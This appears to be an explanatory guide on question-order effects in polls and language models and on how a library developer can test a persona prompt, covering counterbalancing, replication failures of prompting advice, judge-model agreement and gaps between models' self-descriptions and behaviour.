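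Both the first question and a respondent's answer to it can affect how they answer the next one. Most researchers overlooked the effect of the answer before Schuman and Presser's work in 1981. For example, if someone thinks communist countries should keep American reporters out, reciprocity gives them no reason to let communist reporters into the United States.

A Gallup poll from September 1997, which Moore analysed in 2002, shows a larger effect. Gallup asked 1,002 people whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and whether Al Gore was. Of the half who were asked about Clinton first, 50 per cent called Clinton honest and 60 per cent called Gore honest. Of the half who were asked about Gore first, 68 per cent called Gore honest and 57 per cent called Clinton honest. Gore led by 18 points in answers to the first question, but by only 3 in answers to the second.

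Psychologists call this an assimilation effect, because the order of the questions made the two ratings more alike. In a contrast effect, the order makes the ratings differ more. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, give an example from 1995, when Gallup asked the same question about Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole. Among people who answered yes or no, Dole led by 21 points when each man was asked about first and by 31 when each was asked about second. Moore explained the Clinton result by saying that people saw Clinton and Gore as similar. That is plausible, but it would have been hard to predict both results.

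### A regularity in the answers

Order effects of both kinds tend to follow a simple rule. For two yes-or-no questions, A and B, the quantity

p(A yes, B no) + p(A no, B yes)

is about the same whichever question comes first. In other words, order can change how many people say yes to each question, but not how many give different answers to the two. Wang and Busemeyer call this the QQ equality, for "quantum question". These are the Clinton and Gore results, in per cent, for people who answered yes or no to both questions:

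| Whom people called honest | Clinton question first | Gore question first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 48.99 | 56.25 |
| Clinton only | 4.47 | 2.55 |
| Gore only | 17.67 | 19.91 |
| Neither | 28.86 | 21.30 |
| One but not the other | 22.14 | 22.46 |

The last row is the sum of the second and third. When Gore came first, about 7 points more people called both men honest and nearly 8 points fewer called neither honest, but the share who distinguished between them changed by only 0.3 points.

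*Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) tested the rule on 70 national surveys with 651 to 3,006 people each. According to Inside Science, 66 came from the Pew Research Center and four from Gallup. If the rule held perfectly, any rise in "yes to A, no to B" would come with an equal fall in "no to A, yes to B", so the two changes would have a correlation of −1. Busemeyer and Wang (2015) report a correlation of −0.82. The rule also holds when order has no effect, so this result doesn't show how common order effects are.

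The rule failed for a pair of questions about admitting the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson to the Hall of Fame. In one order, 34 per cent of people gave different answers to the two questions, compared with 19 per cent in the other. Wang and Busemeyer had expected this because the pollsters introduced each question with background on the player's misconduct, so the second answer depended on new information as well as on the first question.

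Wang and Busemeyer derived the rule from the mathematics of quantum theory. They don't claim that the brain is a quantum computer. In their model, answering a question changes a person's state of mind, and the next answer starts from the changed state. But a much simpler process can produce the same rule, as Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves. Suppose people repeat their first answer with probability *r* and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. If *p*_A and *p*_B are the chances of a yes to each question when it comes first, the probability of two different answers is

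(1 − *r*) × [*p*_A(1 − *p*_B) + *p*_B(1 − *p*_A)].

Swapping A and B leaves this unchanged, so the rule holds. The share saying yes to B when it comes second changes by *r*(*p*_A − *p*_B), so it always moves towards A's share. Repetition could therefore explain Clinton and Gore but not Gingrich and Dole. Across the surveys, its predictions also had a correlation of only 0.04 with the actual order effects. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* argues that the standard form of the quantum model can't account for both order effects and some other basic properties of people's answers. Pollsters can rely on the pattern even though its cause is disputed.

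### An order effect that did not replicate

Another well-known order effect concerns satisfaction with life. Strack, Martin and Schwarz published a study of it in 1988. In another study, published in 1991, Schwarz, Strack and Mai asked 100 people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The correlation between the two answers was 0.67 when the relationship question came first and 0.32 when it came second. The researchers suggested that the relationship question brought the relationship to mind, so people gave it more weight when they judged their life.

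*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated this with 7,460 people. The correlation was 0.38 with the relationship question first and 0.44 with it second, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original result. Other tasks often came before these two questions and might have interfered, so the researchers also looked at the 470 people who answered them before any other task. For them the correlation was 0.41 in both orders.

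The original sample was too small for this kind of comparison. To compare two correlations, researchers usually convert each to artanh(*r*), where *r* is now the correlation, and subtract. Here the difference is 0.81 − 0.33 = 0.48. With 50 people in each group, the standard error is √(2/47), or about 0.21, so only a difference above 0.40 would have been significant. Like the small priming studies, the experiment could detect only a large effect.

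Researchers don't always find the order effects they expect. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 members of a German online panel about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe, and found no sign that the order of the questions affected the answers.

Even so, order effects have generally replicated better than social priming effects. The national surveys randomly split hundreds or thousands of people between two orders, whereas Bargh's walking experiments had 30 students each. The earlier question also usually bears on the next one, as the question about American reporters does. Unrelated earlier material seems to have very little effect. *Many Labs 1* gave people most of its tasks in random order, and none of the effects depended on when in the session a task came. *Many Labs 2* also found that task order made very little difference. It included a priming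 study in which 4,204 people unscrambled sentences about heat or cold, and the sentences had no effect on how much they worried about global warming.

Relevance isn't enough, however. A person's relationship is clearly relevant to their satisfaction with life, and that effect still failed to replicate.

### Order effects in language models

The order of examples in a prompt can change how a model responds. In 2021 Tony Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to repeat answers near the end of its prompt. A year later Yao Lu and colleagues reported that reordering the same examples could take a model from little better than guessing to nearly the best accuracy of the time, and that a good order for one model might not suit another. Both studies used tasks with right answers, but order can also affect compliance. Dai and Patel's chat models usually complied most when the harmful examples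 came last.

Models are also sensitive to the order of answer options. Kang describes a study in which Rupprecht and colleagues put World Values Survey questions to 18 models in 334,800 simulated interviews. Almost all the models favoured options near the end of the list. People can do this too when an interviewer reads the options aloud. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues found that interviewers' pauses help explain why this happens with some questions more than others. Models receive the whole list as text, so pauses can't explain why they favour later options.

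*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the answer scale moved the average answer of Phi-3-mini, a small model playing survey respondents, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving the model a persona didn't prevent this. The researchers corrected for it by reversing the scale for half the samples. That balances an average over many simulated people, but it doesn't help a reader who asks the library's assistant a question and gets one answer, produced with one order.

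*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) randomised the order in which people and four models answered questions about nearby and distant housing. Order changed all four models' results by 0.10 to 0.37 on the study's main measure. The change in people was 0.04, which was not distinguishable from zero. The study didn't directly test the difference between models and people, so this only suggests that the models were more sensitive to order.

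The experiment most relevant to invented chat turns varied the assistant's own earlier answer. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, wrote six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 subjects, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Each conversation contained one question, an inserted answer of Yes or No, and then a second question on the same subject. The effect, which Armstrong calls the coupling, was

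log odds of Yes after a first Yes − log odds of Yes after a first No.

A positive coupling means the second answer leans the same way as the first. Armstrong tested 3,600 ordered pairs of questions on 22 open models. In 21 of the models, changing the first answer shifted the probability of answering Yes to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the smallest Qwen3 model, it shifted by 71 points.

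A negative coupling can be reasonable, since someone who calls chess a sport may deny that it is mainly a hobby. But the direction varied widely between models, even though they all answered questions from the same set. The coupling was positive for all the tested pairs in the smallest Qwen3 model, for 56 per cent in Gemma-2-9B and for 19 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing the persona reversed the usual effect of an earlier answer. The coupling was positive for 12 per cent of pairs when the system prompt described a survey respondent and for 81 per cent when it described a helpful assistant.

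Armstrong also looked for directions in the models' internal states that record the first answer. Removing one such direction, shared by all the subjects, left at most 17 per cent of the effect in any model, while removing a random direction left most of it. The models seem to store an earlier answer in much the same way but differ in how they use it when answering later questions.

Kang tested whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's answers satisfy the QQ equality and found that they violated it on 13 of 18 pairs of questions. The failures are hard to interpret because the model was nearly certain of most of its answers in 17 of the pairs. In a poll, a figure such as 57 per cent reflects disagreement among many people. A model that says yes with a probability above 99 per cent is more like a single respondent, and one changed answer can violate the equality completely.

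The answer labels also mattered. For one pair of questions from a 1997 survey, the model gave different answers to the two questions far more often in one order than in the other. When Kang swapped the A and B labels, the pattern reversed. Giving the model the persona of a survey respondent didn't solve the problem. Its answers to seven of eight pairs were still nearly deterministic, and six pairs broke the rule.

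### Different causes in people and models

Explanations of human order effects refer to social norms (people want to seem fair to both sides) and memory (the first question brings to mind something they wouldn't otherwise have considered). For a model, reversing two questions changes what text comes before each one and how far away that text is, and the model may simply give more weight to the nearest text.

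The two kinds of explanation can overlap, because models learn from text by people who care about fairness and might reproduce the effect of the reporters question by imitating them. Putting a few paragraphs of unrelated text between the two questions could help distinguish the explanations, since an effect that depends only on distance should fade more than one that depends on the logic of fairness. The library doesn't need to know which explanation is right, but it shouldn't assume that an order effect found in people will appear in its assistant or go in the same direction.

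### Testing the order of a prompt

Pollsters deal with order effects by varying the order of their questions. CBS News, for example, rotates its questions about political candidates. The library can likewise vary the order of its examples while keeping their wording fixed.

With three exchanges, the developer can test all six orders. Eight exchanges have 40,320 possible orders, far too many to test, but a subset that balances the positions is enough, a method researchers call counterbalancing. For four exchanges, A to D, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put each exchange in every position once and directly after each of the others once. Rotating ABCD would balance the positions but not which exchange follows which, because B would directly follow A in three of the four orders. Choosing orders at random gives a less exact balance but works well if there are enough of them.

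Suppose the developer asks 100 medical questions with each order and counts how many the assistant refers to a pharmacist. These results are invented:

| First | Second | Last | Correct referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | Renewal | Cold remedy | 94 |
| Renewal | Novels | Cold remedy | 92 |
| Novels | Cold remedy | Renewal | 85 |
| Cold remedy | Novels | Renewal | 83 |
| Renewal | Cold remedy | Novels | 76 |
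| Cold remedy | Renewal | Novels | 74 |

The average is 84, but the library will use only one of these prompts, and it could be the one that scores 74. The developer should therefore report the lowest and highest results along with the average. Some of the spread is due to chance. At an average of 84 per cent, a score based on 100 answers has a standard error of about 3.7 points, while the standard deviation of the six results is about 8.1. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of √(8.1² − 3.7²), or roughly 7 points, due to order. If the six results had varied by only 3 or 4 points, the developer could reasonably have stopped worrying about order.

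Each test question should start a new conversation, or the assistant's answer to one may affect its answer to the next. The Gallup design works well for measuring how questions affect each other. For example, the developer can ask for the safe dose of a sleeping pill and for a book about insomnia in the same conversation, try both orders, and compare the answers to each question when it comes first and when it comes second. For multiple-choice tests, the developer can reverse the options in half the runs and convert the answers back to the original scale, as *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) did with a depression questionnaire.

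In the invented results, the last exchange matters most. The assistant averages 93 correct referrals when the cold remedy example comes last and 75 when the novels example does. Real results may be less tidy, but the evidence of recency effects is strong enough that the developer should choose the last example with the most care. The cold remedy is the obvious choice here, but the developer should first run the harmless requests too, in case ending on a referral makes the assistant refer people who ask about detective novels to a pharmacist. Part of the lead of the best of the six orders will also be luck, so the developer should test that order again on new questions.

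## Testing whether a persona prompt works

The library's developer has drafted a prompt with a description and example exchanges in a chosen order, but still has to test whether it works on the model that readers will use. Published advice can't replace that test, because several well-known prompting techniques failed when other researchers tried them.

### Prompting advice that did not hold up

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, repeated five findings about prompts on six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. They picked 750 reasoning tasks by hand, because the standard collections contained many faulty ones, and compared accuracy with and without each technique:

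| Technique | Original finding | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "Let's think step by step" | Accuracy up 36% on average | No change on average |
| Telling the model it is an expert | Better answers in 48.5% of comparisons | Up 1%, not significant |
| Adding a plea such as "This is very important to my career" | Performance up 115% | Up 1%, not significant |
| Describing the user as very educated or very uneducated | Worse answers for the uneducated user | No significant difference |
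| Giving the task twice | Accuracy up 2.5% to 2.9% | Significant only for the two Llama 3 models |

The 115 per cent improvement came from choosing the best of 11 pleas. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged all 11 using the original study's figures, the improvement was about 4 per cent. The same kind of selection also inflated Wang and colleagues' average for role prompts.

The other failures don't prove that the original findings were false. Newer models often reason step by step without being told to, in which case the instruction would add nothing. The original study of expert prompts rated the quality of answers, while the replication measured accuracy, so an expert persona might still improve how an answer reads. With 150 tasks per benchmark, the replication could also miss modest effects in a single model. Even a gain of 8.7 points for one Llama model was not statistically significant,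 although a general improvement of 36 per cent would have been obvious.

Politeness is another popular technique. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 198 difficult science questions, 100 times each with every prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 percentage points between these two prompts on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Across all 198 questions, the two prompts did about equally well. A developer who tried only a few questions could have concluded that either prompt was better.

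### Write down the pass marks first

Before looking at any results, the developer should list what the assistant must do and how often. Once a draft's score is known, it is easy to choose a pass mark that the draft meets. In *JudgeSense*, a study of models that score other models' answers, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) set two of their four accuracy thresholds when they could already see the accuracies, so they report all four only as descriptive checks.

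The choice of pass mark can change a test's conclusion. With an instruction on how to format its answer, GPT-4o answered about 47 per cent of Meincke and colleagues' questions correctly in most of its 100 tries, but only 30 per cent in all 100. Removing the instruction lowered the all-tries figure by 8.6 points and barely changed the majority figure. Someone who counted only majorities would have missed that the instruction made the model more consistent.

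For the library, the list might look like this:

| Behaviour | Test requests | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Brief answers | Renewals, opening hours | At most three sentences in 90% of replies |
| Full answers where needed | Family history, research help | A librarian rates 90% as complete |
| Referral to a pharmacist | Questions about doses and safety | At least 19 of 20 tries for every question |
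| No recommended dose | The same questions | None in 300 replies |
| No over-refusal | Poison in novels, history of the opium trade | At most 2% refused |

An average is the wrong standard for referrals, because an assistant could score 95 per cent overall while failing every time on one medicine. Even if the assistant gives no dose in *n* independent replies, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, so 300 replies without a dose only rule out rates above roughly 1 per cent.

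### Compare four prompts

A high score for the finished prompt doesn't show that the examples caused it. The developer needs to send the same requests with four prompts:

| Prompt | Contents | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | No persona text | What the model does anyway |
| Description | The description and written rules | What the words add to the bare model |
| Neutral examples | The description plus unrelated exchanges of equal length | Whether any extra text has an effect |
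| Real examples | The description plus the library's exchanges | What the content of the examples adds |

The neutral exchanges should sound like the model's ordinary replies and avoid medicine, books and refusals. They should match the real ones in total length and number of turns. Dai and Patel cut every example to 2,000 characters to limit differences in length. Trimming can leave an answer unfinished, so it is better to write exchanges of the right length.

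A developer can tell whether a prompt's examples help or do harm only by comparing it with a version that has none. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), two examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score from 0.46–0.59 to 0.82–0.91 (95 per cent confidence intervals), but lowered the larger Llama 3.3 70B's score from 0.86–0.95 to 0.57–0.69. With five examples, the larger model's score recovered somewhat but was still lower than with none.

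### Why 2,000 answers can amount to one test

Suppose the developer sends 2,000 different requests with one set of examples, and 80 per cent of the replies pass. The margin of sampling error, at 95 per cent confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000) ≈ 0.018,

or about ±2 points. That is a fair estimate for this exact prompt on this model, provided the requests resemble those that readers will send. But sooner or later somebody will rewrite an exchange, and the ±2 doesn't cover that.

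If the true success rates of different example sets have a standard deviation of 6 points, a new set could differ from the average by up to about 12 points (1.96 × 6). With an average of 80 per cent, its success rate could be anywhere from 68 to 92 per cent. The set that the developer tested may also be unusually good or bad, so its success rate could differ from a new set's by up to about 17 points (1.96 × √2 × 6).

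As with a single wording, collecting more replies to one set of example dialogues doesn't show whether the result holds for other sets. Two thousand replies to one set are like 2,000 blood pressure readings from one patient, which describe that patient precisely but can't show whether a drug works for others.

The developer could instead write ten sets and collect 200 replies with each. The variance of the average has one part from the sets and one from sampling:

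6²/10 + 0.9² ≈ 3.6 + 0.8 = 4.4.

Its square root is 2.1 points, which gives a margin of about ±4. Because the developer has to estimate the spread from only ten sets, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.26 and the margin to nearly ±5. This margin is wider than the ±2 for the same 2,000 replies because it applies to how well such examples work in general. With a single set, the developer cannot estimate the spread at all.

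The library will deploy only one of the ten sets, and it may as well be the best. As with the best order, part of its lead will be luck. In this invented case, it would beat the average by about 10 points, about 2 of them due to luck. It therefore needs a fresh test before the developer compares it with the pass marks.

Sending the same request repeatedly creates a similar problem. If the developer sends 200 requests ten times each, the 2,000 replies are worth only

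2,000 / [1 + (10 − 1)ρ]

independent ones, where ρ measures how alike the replies to one request are. At ρ = 0.5, that is about 364, and the margin doubles to ±4 even for a single set. Repeated tries are still useful for finding requests that fail only sometimes.

A spread of 6 points between prompts with different examples is realistic. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had one model answer questions about video clips and a second model judge the answers. The judge accepted 55 per cent of answers when the prompt had no example. With five prompts that each contained a different worked example, the share ranged from 53 to 71 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The example drawn for a pilot gave the highest share, so testing it alone would have suggested a gain of 16 points. The average gain was 5.9 points, which was not statistically significant.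 Both models saw the example, so some of the spread may come from its effect on the judge.

With four examples in each prompt, all the sets scored within about 4 points of each other except one, which distorted the judging. Larger sets may average out the peculiarities of individual examples. But in *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), sets of three still gave different results in extracting information from documents, even when the researchers selected them by the same rule.

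Whether to test more prompts or sample more answers to each one depends on the task. *p1* (2026) reports that on IFBench, which tests whether models follow constraints, scores varied more between system prompts than between repeated answers to one prompt. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, scores varied more between repeated answers. Keeping to a persona is more like following constraints than solving maths problems, so testing more sets of example dialogues is probably more useful than sampling more answers with each set.

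Thirty exchanges by several librarians would make ten sets of three. The developer should also counterbalance their order and keep the test requests separate from the examples. Dai and Patel did the latter by drawing the two from different collections. If a test request also appeared among the examples, the assistant could pass by copying the answer from its prompt.

### The dispute over prompt sensitivity

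Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, think that much of the variation in scores between prompts comes from the scoring method. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 wordings of the instructions. A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to check which option the model gives the highest probability, without reading its reply. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on one benchmark had a standard deviation of 28 points across the wordings. When a judge model compared the replies with the correct answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

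The rankings of four open models also became much more stable across wordings, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Careful software for checking maths answers was about as stable as a judge model, so the improvement didn't require one. Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust than earlier studies suggested.

Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this only moves the question to the judge, which has a prompt of its own. They gave 25 judge models 880 items, each with two wordings of the same instruction, such as asking whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". They also repeated one wording unchanged, because a judge can disagree with itself by chance. Rewording reduced agreement by this much more than repetition did:

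| What the judge decided | Extra loss of agreement |
|---|---|
| How coherent a summary is, from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Whether a statement is correct | 5.7 points |
| Which of two responses is better | 4.5 points |
| Which of two passages is more relevant | 3.4 points |

Seven of the 25 judges came from one company and probably share much of their training, so they aren't seven independent tests. After Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for this, only the first two losses were clearly larger than the 2 points they had chosen as a meaningful effect. If they had counted every judge as independent, all four losses would have been clearly larger than 2 points.

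*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) argues that real users do more than paraphrase. The researchers changed the wording of benchmark questions without changing their meaning, and recorded the largest loss of accuracy within each kind of change. Typos and other word-level changes lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. Paraphrases lowered it by only 0.4 points for Claude and about 1 point or less for most of the open models, but by 5.7 for GPT-5. The researchers attribute up to half of the variation in a model's results to changes in the prompt. They treat that share as an upper limit because they ran each version only once, so it includes some random variation.

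The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that most models' average accuracy stays about the same when a prompt is paraphrased, and Hua and colleagues didn't test typos. A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. When people checked the replies in Hua and colleagues' study, they reached the same verdict across all 12 wordings on 73 per cent of questions, but on only 52 per cent of the hardest science questions. Meincke and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the politeness of prompts.

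Hua and colleagues' findings give the library reason to check its scoring before blaming the prompt. Software that searches replies for the word "pharmacist" would fail "please ask at your local chemist" and pass "you don't need a pharmacist, just take two". A developer who used it might think that one set of examples produced fewer referrals when it only produced different wording. Hua and colleagues' judge was stable on exam questions, but it had the correct answer to compare each reply with. A judge that has to decide whether a reply is friendly has no such answer, so it may be less stable.

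### Score blind, with a checked judge

The developer should remove any labels showing which prompt produced each reply, then score the replies from all four prompts in random order. Software can count sentences, and a judge model can classify each reply by whether it refers the reader to a pharmacist, but people have to check the judge model first. Two librarians could classify the same 200 replies separately, settle their disagreements and compare the results with the model's classifications.

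The percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading. Suppose 90 per cent of the replies contain a referral, and a useless judge accepts 90 per cent of them at random. It would still agree with the librarians 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A judge that agreed with the librarians 85 per cent of the time would have a kappa of only 0.17, where 1 is perfect. The judge that Luz de Araujo and colleagues used for their long conversations had a kappa of 0.65 against 250 human ratings, a level researchers usually call substantial. The two people who labelled Ahmad and colleagues' answers had a kappa of about 0.69 with each other, but that study's judge had a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.36 against their consensus.

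Examples can bias a judge as well. Ahmad and colleagues kept 200 answers fixed and changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt. When three of the four showed an accepted answer, the judge accepted 86 per cent of the answers, while people accepted 56.5 per cent. The judge wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. When three of the four showed a rejected answer, it accepted 58 per cent, close to the human figure. The researchers tested only one set of mostly accepted examples, and its mix of questions was also different, so the cause isn't certain. Still, it is easy to give a judge equal numbers of passes and failures.

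Given Bellibatlu and colleagues' results, asking a judge several yes-or-no questions is safer than asking for a rating from 1 to 5. The developer can also score a sample with two wordings of the judge's instructions to see whether the verdicts change. In a small test on ten questions, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that rewording changed the majority verdict on several of them. Adding more judges has limited benefit. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite Kohli's finding that nine leading judge models made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes.

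### Self-description and conduct

A model's description of itself may not match what it does, so asking the assistant whether it refers medical questions to a pharmacist may be less reliable than sending it hundreds of them, though it is much quicker. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 25 models how far they agreed with statements about four personality traits, then put the models in scenarios based on the same statements. The answers poorly predicted what the models did, and often didn't show which models would display more of a trait than others. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that agreeable people tend to be more sycophantic, but that this link was weak or absent in models.

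One possible explanation is that questionnaires designed for people measure the wrong traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) therefore used 100 questions about five traits on which models do differ. It compared the answers with 2,500 samples of the models' writing, rated by 151 people and three judge models. The self-descriptions matched the behaviour only for verbosity.

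Its results for responsiveness also show that a developer who checked a questionnaire against judge models alone could think it far more accurate than it is. The models' self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same samples.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) is more optimistic. When models answered detailed questions about a specific behaviour in the same session as the test, their answers predicted their behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs. In separate sessions, the answers no longer predicted sycophancy, but they were almost as predictive as before on two other tasks, one of which measured how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy. Answering the questions first might influence what the model does later in the same session, though the paper attributes the pattern to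 differences between the tasks. The library's readers won't give the assistant a questionnaire first, so the results from separate sessions are the relevant ones.

The developer should rely on the assistant's conduct to test anything that could harm a reader, including referrals, doses and refusals. Length is easy to count, so there is no need to ask the assistant about it. A questionnaire can help narrow down a large number of drafts with little effort, as long as the remaining drafts go through the full test. It is the right test only for how the assistant replies when readers ask about the assistant itself, such as whether they are talking to a librarian, because the self-description is then the conduct being tested.

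### Repeat the test in long conversations and after updates

A prompt that passes on the first message should then be tested with the same requests later in a conversation. The developer can reuse the method and drift measures from Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study, adding the requests to saved conversations of several lengths. They generated every conversation twice, with the user's messages in a different order, so that one awkward message was less likely to distort the results. Their comparison with no persona is also worth copying, because without it a developer might mistake a problem that affects the model in any long conversation for a fading persona.

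A prompt that tested well can stop working when the model is updated. Vaugrante and colleagues recommend recording the model's version and the date of every test, since companies don't always announce what they have changed. The library should use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and save the requests, prompts and replies from each test. After an update, the developer should run all four prompts again, because the new model may follow the written rules so well that the examples no longer add anything.

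### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What it suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The real examples do no better than the description | The examples add nothing on this model | Remove them, keep the written rules and test again |
| Neutral examples do as well as the real ones | Extra text or turns cause the change | Try shorter examples or a clearer description |
| One example set does far better than the others | Luck, or an unnoticed feature of that set | Test it on new requests and look for what differs |
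| The average passes, but some requests fail nearly every time | The average hides a gap | Add a rule for those requests, then test similar new ones |
| Referrals rise, and so do refusals of harmless requests | The assistant has become more cautious in general | Pair each refusal with an answered request on the same subject |
| The score changes when the judge's instructions do | The judge is unreliable | Use yes-or-no questions and check the judge against people again |
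| The judge accepts almost everything | The judge is lenient, or its examples are mostly passes | Balance its examples and count its wrong acceptances |
| The assistant describes itself correctly but behaves as before | The examples changed only its self-description | Ignore the questionnaire and rewrite the rules |
| The first reply passes, but the twentieth fails | Persona drift | Repeat the rules during the conversation and test at several lengths |
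| The score changes, but the prompt hasn't | The provider may have updated the model | Check the version and run all four prompts again |
| Somebody set the pass mark after seeing the score | The result may only reflect the choice of mark | Fix the mark and run the test on new requests |
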